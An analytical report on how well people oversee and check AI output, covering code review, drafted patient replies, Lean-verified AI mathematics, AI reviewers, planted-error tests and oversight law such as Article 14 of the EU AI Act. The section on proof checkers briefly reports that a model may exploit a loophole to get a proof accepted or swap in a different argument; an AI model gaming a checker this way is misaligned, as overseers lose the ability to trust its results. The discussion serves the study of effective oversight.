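The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

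| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviews with comments therefore accounted for nearly all of the fall in human review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and that the extra work mostly received a quick approval or no human review. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures do not measure how closely anyone looked.

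The waiting times support this interpretation. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before output rose, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped this kind of review, not because reviewers got faster.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers submitted more bug fixes in the fortnight after an AI-written change, but their new features increased by almost the same amount.

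This is less reassuring than it sounds, because neither measure includes errors that nobody notices. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The changes that the company labels as AI-written may also tend to be safer ones.

The company's experience fits the delegation model but does not confirm it. Reviewers had less time per pull request, but the AI tools also improved considerably over the same period, and either change should reduce checking. The first reason would worry a manager more, and the data cannot separate the two. Some of the change was also due to company policy, since late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

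When people did review pull requests written by AI, He and colleagues found that these took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion and attracted about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret these results as more engagement by reviewers, but AI may have written the more complex changes.

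*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests another reason. Developers reported that people who submit AI-written code sometimes take little responsibility for it, and that the code's purpose can be unclear. A reviewer can normally ask a colleague why they wrote a line a certain way, but asking doesn't help if the AI made that choice. This supports Feng and Liu's point about reconstructing the reasoning behind the work. In the same study, 41% of surveyed developers reported pressure to review faster, and developers said the size and number of AI-written changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

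### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors can take longer to correct a drafted reply to a patient's message than to write one themselves. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing using 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients from a large hospital system's patient portal. They used most of the conversations for training and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

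Their method compares a draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. A language model searches the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply. Content found only in the reply counts as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counts as a deletion. The model agreed with human experts on 96% of these comparisons.

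In one test, clinicians wrote replies to 300 real messages without their usual time pressure. Three small language models with no special training for the task also drafted replies. On average, only 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinician wrote. If a doctor would write four sentences, the draft has roughly 15, of which one is useful, so the doctor would have to delete 14 and write three.

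The researchers combined the two percentages into a score from 0 to 1, which was 0.10 for these drafts. When they compared only general themes, such as giving a medical assessment or explaining a plan, the score was 0.58. So the drafts often covered the right themes but with different content. They were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI's draft reply said the medication might require some adjustment to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The correction was only a short sentence, but the physician had to think about the patient's symptoms independently to know it was needed.

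The scores probably overstate the work involved. They count deleting text as just as much work as adding it, but a doctor can delete a paragraph in a second. They also count any difference from one clinician's reply as something to edit, although another good clinician would have written a different reply. A doctor doesn't need to make an acceptable draft match what they would have written.

The researchers did not time doctors as they edited, but Dartmouth says the team plans to study this next. The evidence on time so far is informal. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch, and guesses that drafts would become substantially useful only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of each one.

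Training can bring drafts closer to what doctors write. Dartmouth reports that adapting the models improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. But on the public set of 100 test messages, the best method for the small models raised the content-matching score only from 0.16 to 0.20, so a doctor who wanted the draft to say what they would have written would still have to change most of it.

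Seegmiller and colleagues point out that a poor draft can do harm either by taking up the doctor's time with corrections or by being sent uncorrected. A clinic that measured only how quickly its doctors replied would mistake sending the uncorrected draft for a success.

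## Methods that make errors easier to find

Linking a claim to its source can make an error easier to find. A reviewer may have to read a whole judicial opinion to discover that a brief misdescribes it, but if the brief links its claim to the paragraph it relies on, the check takes a minute. On the five-grade scale used earlier, the link moves the error from "someone must redo the work" to "a lookup settles it". The link doesn't help the reviewer notice an argument that the brief should have made but didn't. Every other method also makes only some errors easier to find.

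### Tests and formal proofs

A software test can move an error to the top of the scale, where the work fails by itself. The program described earlier charged a late fee one day too soon, on invoices exactly 30 days old. If a programmer writes a test that gives the program such an invoice and checks that it charges no fee, the test fails the first time anyone runs it.

Someone still has to think of testing an invoice on day 30. A language model can write the tests, but if it misread the rule as "30 days or more" when it wrote the program, it may repeat the mistake in the test and require a fee on day 30. The test then passes, which makes the faulty program look even more correct.

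A correct proof covers every case, not just those selected for testing, but long proofs can be too difficult for people to verify. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the proof as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

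Proof assistants such as Lean make errors in mathematical proofs easier to find. A user writes the theorem and each step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If there is a gap that a tired referee might miss, the kernel rejects the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

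OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that none of the three came with code in Lean, a proof-checking language. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign on a page of algebra, but in Lean it would normally cause a later step to fail the check.

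OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. We can't tell from these early corrections how many errors remain, because nobody had time to read 722 papers in a day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians would then at least have known which manuscripts most needed their attention.

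### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that the code proves the statement written in it, but not that this statement is the intended one.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. One way to write it is that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the translator leaves out "larger than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would then accept a very short, valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

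In OpenAI's release, anyone who checked could often see the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code. The Xena post, as quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI supplied the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem, but a hurried reader could assume that it did.

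Lean still helps a great deal, because comparing two statements is far less work than checking a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude's help, that is about 17 million lines long in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed full confidence in the proof. No person could read the whole proof, but a mathematician can read the statement of the hypothesis and the definitions it uses.

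The kernel can be faulty. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. According to Xena, AI-written code needs further tests because a model may exploit a loophole to get its proof accepted. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

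A written proof can be wrong even when Lean has correctly checked the theorem it claims to prove. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. An AI translating a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it, because it only needs to produce a proof that Lean accepts. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters little to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on an argument that nobody has checked.

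Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Because this claim is about all possible texts, it is weak evidence about how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. Their worked examples of mistranslation are more useful to a reviewer.

Proof checkers also don't test whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions unknown to the person who runs a website about the problems. Lean would have accepted those proofs. A literature search could expose the error, but it is never quite complete.

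Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a claim because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such claims, but says he does not know that they are true until he has studied them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because anyone can rerun Lean's check, which is not true of an expert's opinion. But the objection matters for professionals who have to explain their work as well as vouch for it.

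Most professional work has no formal statement to prove. A programmer could state the late-fee rule precisely enough for a proof, but nobody could do the same for the advice to settle a lawsuit.

### Links to sources

A link from a claim to its source helps only if it leads to the relevant passage, rather than just to a real document, as the "hallucination-free" legal citations did.

The link may also lead to the system's own notes instead of the source. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an AI reviewer for research papers that keeps a log as it reads. Each strength or weakness in its final review must cite log entries, so a reader can trace where the point came from. An audit found that the cited entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the reviewed paper. A reader who checks only the log can therefore miss that about one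 cited entry in eight misrepresents the paper. If a point cites three entries and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are faithful is only about 66% (0.872³).

Links also cover only what the system wrote. On a benchmark of planted logical errors, the system's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing method. The links gave a reader no help with the other 73%. To show omissions, links would have to run from the source to the draft, as in the fact lists for clinical notes.

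### Explanations

Developers often add an explanation so that a reviewer can judge an answer by the reasons for it. But explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the advice based on a general impression of the system's competence.

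*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check for themselves. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations made checking easier. The researchers interpret this as people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, much as the worker does in the delegation model.

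Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only when they make the answer possible to verify, and that most explanations do not. A route drawn through a maze is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can follow it and see whether it passes through a wall. A coloured patch on a scan, however, shows which region influenced a classifier, but a doctor still has to decide whether that region contains a tumour.

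Later experiments with language models mostly support this argument. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims using either search results or a model's explanation. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Explanations both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than with search results.

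Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is easy to notice and can expose a wrong answer that would otherwise look fine. But training a model to give more consistent explanations will remove that signal unless its answers also improve.

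None of these participants were reviewing work in their own profession, and a specialist may notice a bad reason that a layperson would accept. But persuasive reasons also seem to have misled the consultants in the brand experiment, who were professionals.

### Answering before seeing the system's answer

A reviewer can write down an answer before opening the system's draft, then compare the two. This is one of the few methods that make errors of judgement easier to notice, because it provides an independent second opinion.

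Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some people made a choice before seeing the suggestion. Others had to wait or click a button to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation straight away did. But people liked them less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

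Asking professionals to record their own findings before they see an AI's may have drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first seems to have raised their threshold for agreeing with the AI without changing their ability to tell when it was wrong.

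That helps reviewers who defer too much but may harm the work of those who already reject good advice. People also tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it.

A reviewer who answers before seeing the system's output repeats part of its work. The radiologists who did this took no longer, but they would have read the X-ray anyway. A lawyer checking a ten-page memo would not write another one first, but could spend five minutes listing the points it should cover. The list might help the lawyer notice a missing argument, but not an invented case in a footnote, because the list has no footnotes. It also can't expose a mistake that the lawyer and the system both make.

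### A second model as checker

A second language model can read a whole document in minutes for very little money. The model that caught 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors cost about 30 cents per paper. Litvak also mentions a University of Chicago study across eight subject areas in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors.

Litvak made seven deletions that every system missed. One removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with the information about preregistration, the filing of a public plan before a study begins. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out measures that gave unwelcome results, but no system did. All of Litvak's detection figures are somewhat provisional, because a language model decided which comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak checked only a sample of those decisions.

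*Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a benchmark of 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints and graded as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value from the cited paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. The table gives the average detection rate of ten AI reviewers on the astrophysics papers.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
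|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |

Even when a paper claimed the opposite of what its source had found, the AI reviewers missed the error three-quarters of the time. Most of the reviewers never opened the source. Among general errors, they found typos, which counted as subtle, more often than clear inconsistencies between methods and results. So, as with the legal errors discussed earlier, an error's severity is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

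The coding agent Claude Code could download papers but never did, and with detailed instructions it found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system built by the researchers who ran the comparison, has to retrieve the cited papers and found 46.7%. The difference disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models could already recall more of that literature.

Instructions also affect how many errors a model finds. Replacing a one-sentence request for a referee report with detailed instructions raised Claude Code's overall detection rate on the astrophysics papers from 28.8% to 61.0%. It began writing short programs to check the numbers, which it could already do. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that one added instruction to cross-check raised detection by two older open models from 12.1% to 22.2%. That rate is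 still very poor, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

In the benchmark, Skepthical detected 70.6% of the planted errors, and GPT-5.5 with a short checklist detected 68.9%. On clean astrophysics papers, the judges rated 2.8% of Skepthical's flags as clearly false, compared with 17.1% of GPT-5.5's. These last two percentages are shares of flags, not false-alarm rates. On these figures, the main benefit of Skepthical's more complex system is that a person wastes less time on bad flags.

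However, the comparison may favour Skepthical. Mathematics accounted for half of all false flags, and the researchers judged the mathematics flags using Skepthical's own mathematics module. People checked the matching of flags to planted errors for only one paper.

A reviewer can learn little from a checker whose error rates are unknown. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". From this one verdict, a reviewer can't tell whether the model found a real flaw or calls most unfamiliar proofs hallucinations.

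The benchmark also excludes novelty, significance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, because these rarely have a clear right answer. A system could therefore score highly on it and still miss every error of judgement in a paper.

### When pooling checkers helps

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each catches 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. If they always miss the same errors, together they still catch only 70%. Between these two cases, the share they both miss is 0.09 + r × 0.21, where r is the correlation between their results.

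| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | Errors caught together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

On the astrophysics papers, the correlations between six reviewing systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For citation errors, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04. They detected 46.7% and 26.7% of these errors respectively, which implies that using both would catch about 60%, a useful gain over the stronger system alone.

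Litvak's results also show where pooling stops helping. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so one would expect no such misses among 100 errors. In fact, all eleven missed the same seven errors. Adding an eleventh checker with the same weakness in detecting deletions was therefore almost useless for those errors. Running the same model three times also found no new errors.

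Pooling also adds false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of good documents, independently of each other, together they flag almost 10%. Requiring both to agree would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but the detection rate would fall from 91% to 49%. The eleven systems in Litvak's test made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. To benefit from all 93 catches, an author would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper.

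A team adding a second checker should choose one that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is less accurate overall. A program that recalculates totals and a person who looks for omissions may make a better pair than two leading language models.

### Measuring reviewers at work

An organisation can plant errors in live work to measure how well a particular reviewer does on an ordinary working day, which none of the methods above can show. Airport security services similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was not there.

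Measuring a reviewer's detection rate reliably takes many planted errors. If the true rate is 60%, a test with 20 errors has a margin of about 21 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 errors. A reviewer who reads 50 documents a day, with one planted error per 100 documents, would need 184 working days to see that many.

Planting one error in every 20 documents would shorten this to about 37 days, but it would also make reviewers more alert, so the measured detection rate would overstate how often they catch errors from a system that seldom errs. The extra alertness could still be worthwhile because it helps reviewers catch real errors, though they would also raise more false alarms and spend time on the planted errors.

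Anyone who plants errors to test reviewers must also remove the ones the reviewers miss. Suppose a clinic signs 10,000 notes a year, plants errors in 100 of them, and its doctors miss 40. Software must restore the original text of all 40 notes before anyone relies on them. If the software fails once in 1,000 attempts, a planted error enters a patient's record about once in 25 years. A clinic could reasonably accept that risk if the test prevents more errors than it introduces, but it should check whether this is likely before it starts.

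Testing whether reviewers catch errors is safer with altered copies of old cases than with errors planted in current ones, because no current patient depends on the copies. This method suits a radiologist who reads images of strangers better than a family doctor, who would notice a note about a visit that never happened.

A blind second review can estimate a reviewer's detection rate without planted errors. If a second reviewer checks a sample of documents without seeing the first reviewer's corrections and finds 20 real errors, 12 of which the first reviewer had caught, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. Like pooling, this method misses errors that are hard for both reviewers to find, so the true rate is probably lower. Planted errors can include hard ones, but only of the kinds that someone thinks to plant.

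Secret tests also deceive the people who take them. An employer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that tests will occur, but not when, and by revealing each planted error soon afterwards. If a planted error is not revealed, a doctor might blame the AI scribe for it and stop trusting an accurate system. Patients and clients also have a claim to be told about the tests, because the tests use their records and take up some of the attention meant for them.

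Reviewers will also respond to how the employer uses the results. If missed errors count against them but false alarms do not, the easiest way to score well is to flag nearly everything. An employer who wants to know whether review works therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate too, which means finding out which flagged documents were correct.

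## Human oversight in law and professional rules

Many laws and professional codes let an organisation use a learned system only if a person oversees it. Oversight means that someone examines the system's outputs or operation and can intervene. It is nominal when that person merely approves outputs, and effective when they find and correct errors. An outsider may be unable to tell the two apart, because the person signs off in both cases.

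### What a signature combines

A signature usually implies that the signer looked for errors, had the power to change the result and is responsible for it. These roles can belong to different people. The physician who reads Nolla's acne prescriptions after they have gone out can find an error but can't stop the prescription. A hospital director can withdraw an AI scribe from every clinic but never reads the notes. A junior doctor who has to sign 40 notes before going home is responsible for all of them, even if they don't have time to read most of them. A rule that requires only a signature therefore makes someone responsible for errors without ensuring that anyone looks for them.

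A reviewer needs competence, information, time, authority and a usable reference standard to find and correct errors. Suppose a machine learning system reads benefits applications and recommends granting or refusing each one. A clerk who approves 200 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

| Condition | The clerk's position |
|---|---|
| Competence | Decided applications by hand for ten years |
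| Information | Sees a summary, but has to open another program to see the payslips |
| Time | Has 2.4 minutes per case, but reading a whole file takes 11 |
| Authority | Can overrule the system, but each override takes 20 minutes of paperwork |
| Reference standard | An income limit in most cases, but in some the question is whether the applicant is "vulnerable" |

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. If an override takes as long as about eight other cases, a clerk who is behind schedule has a reason to approve a doubtful case.

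Suppose that 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, and that a careful reading would catch eight of them but a quick look only two. If the clerk instead read about 43 files in full and passed the rest unread, the clerk would find fewer than two errors on average. Reading every file in full would take about 37 hours, a day's work for five clerks.

This clerk already knows the job, so training would help little. Displaying the payslips beside the recommendation might help much more. If that cut the reading time to three minutes, two clerks could check all 200 files in a day. Even then, they would have no firm standard for deciding who is vulnerable.

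### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has human oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for deciding on benefits, hiring and credit, and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the main rule as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Most of the article is about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

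- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 14 covers the clerk's authority and some of the information the clerk needs, but it doesn't mention workload. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but neither article limits the number of cases a person reviews per day or sets a minimum rate for detecting errors. A provider could therefore supply a system that people can oversee effectively to an office where nobody has time to oversee it.

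The duty concerning automation bias is limited, because it requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the tendency. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong but still relied on them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the clerk's screen, but only the office, as the deployer, can reduce the clerk's caseload of 200.

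Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which would have made compliance much more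 expensive.

Systems already on the market have more time to comply or are exempt. If a provider sells a credit-scoring system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties never apply to it. Other copies of the same model can also stay on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits office could keep using its present software for almost four more years.

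The amendment also softened a duty that applies to AI systems in general. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The duties in Article 14 have not begun to apply, so nobody can yet measure how well the article works. Regulators are preparing, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a guideline on it.

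### Lawyers' duties to verify

Much professional use of machine learning systems falls outside Article 14. For example, the high-risk list covers systems that help judges interpret the law, but not the ordinary tools that lawyers use to draft briefs. Lawyers' duties to check their work come mainly from professional rules and the courts.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the association's existing model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their own binding rules on those model rules. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already compared a smaller sample of summaries with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract.

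This is sensible, since a tool that required a full reading each time would save little work. But the opinion does not specify a sample size. A lawyer who checks 20 summaries and finds none faulty can rule out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 summaries with none faulty.

The opinion also lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the time they spend reviewing a draft for accuracy and completeness, so the client pays for verification. Lawyers who charge a fixed fee are not paid extra for that time, so they earn more per hour if they check less.

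Courts have mostly relied on duties that predate language models. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that their colleagues comply.

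That addition matters because a junior lawyer can check a citation but may not control the deadline. Otherwise, lawyers are much better placed than the clerk to find an invented case. They know how to look it up in a legal database, which usually settles whether it exists, and they can delete the citation without anyone's permission. The same duty is less useful for catching errors of judgement, such as a weak argument.

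### A medical rule based on review

Under a 2016 amendment to the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption, so mammogram classifiers are still regulated as devices.

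The rule gives companies a commercial reason to show where a recommendation comes from. But it depends on what doctors can do and what the maker intends, rather than on evidence of what doctors actually do. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies could see each patient's message and still missed most of the errors.

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 documents about human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

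An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. European regulators have tried to prevent this by stating in guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ban is therefore harder to avoid than its wording suggests, but someone still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score.

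Giving people real discretion doesn't necessarily help either. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule risk scores to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

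The documents that call for "meaningful" oversight never define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information themselves. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree but are often wrong when they do, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training.

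How often a person agrees with a system is a poor test of oversight, though some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really overseeing the system. Suppose two clerks each review 200 cases, of which the system got 10 wrong, and each overrides 10, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. One overrides exactly the wrong decisions and leaves no errors. The other chooses at random, so on average corrects half an error and turns 9.5 correct decisions into wrong ones, which leaves 19 errors instead of 10.

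Green also claims that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems. When people object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision, and the objection loses its force even though the algorithm is no better. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, though one remark cannot show how common that belief is.

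Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges use the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required the score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

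The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because a court can consistently hold that a score may affect some sentences and still find that it made no difference in the case before it. But this doesn't answer the practical objection that judges may not know how much a score has influenced them. A list of concerns also gives a judge no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

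Green's case is strongest for predictions such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year, which nobody can look up. It is also odd for an agency to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than people and then expect the same people to correct it. Green concludes that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This does not apply to invented citations, because checking a brief's citations is much easier than writing the brief. Some people also oversee predictions well. Green acknowledges that staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

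Green would let a government agency use a high-stakes algorithm only if it first justified the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then got public approval. The benefits office would have to test its clerk and would discover that the clerk misses eight errors in ten. The proposal would take time and money, but it would make agencies check whether human oversight works, which a signature requirement does not.

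### Blame and the moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Even when nobody intends it, the nearest human operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a system over which they had little control.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) presents Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. The plane flew into a storm between Brazil and France in 2009, and ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure its speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the automation and decided how much practice pilots would get flying without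 it.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A careful investigation might have prevented the arrest, but the department's leaders chose to use a system with that error rate.

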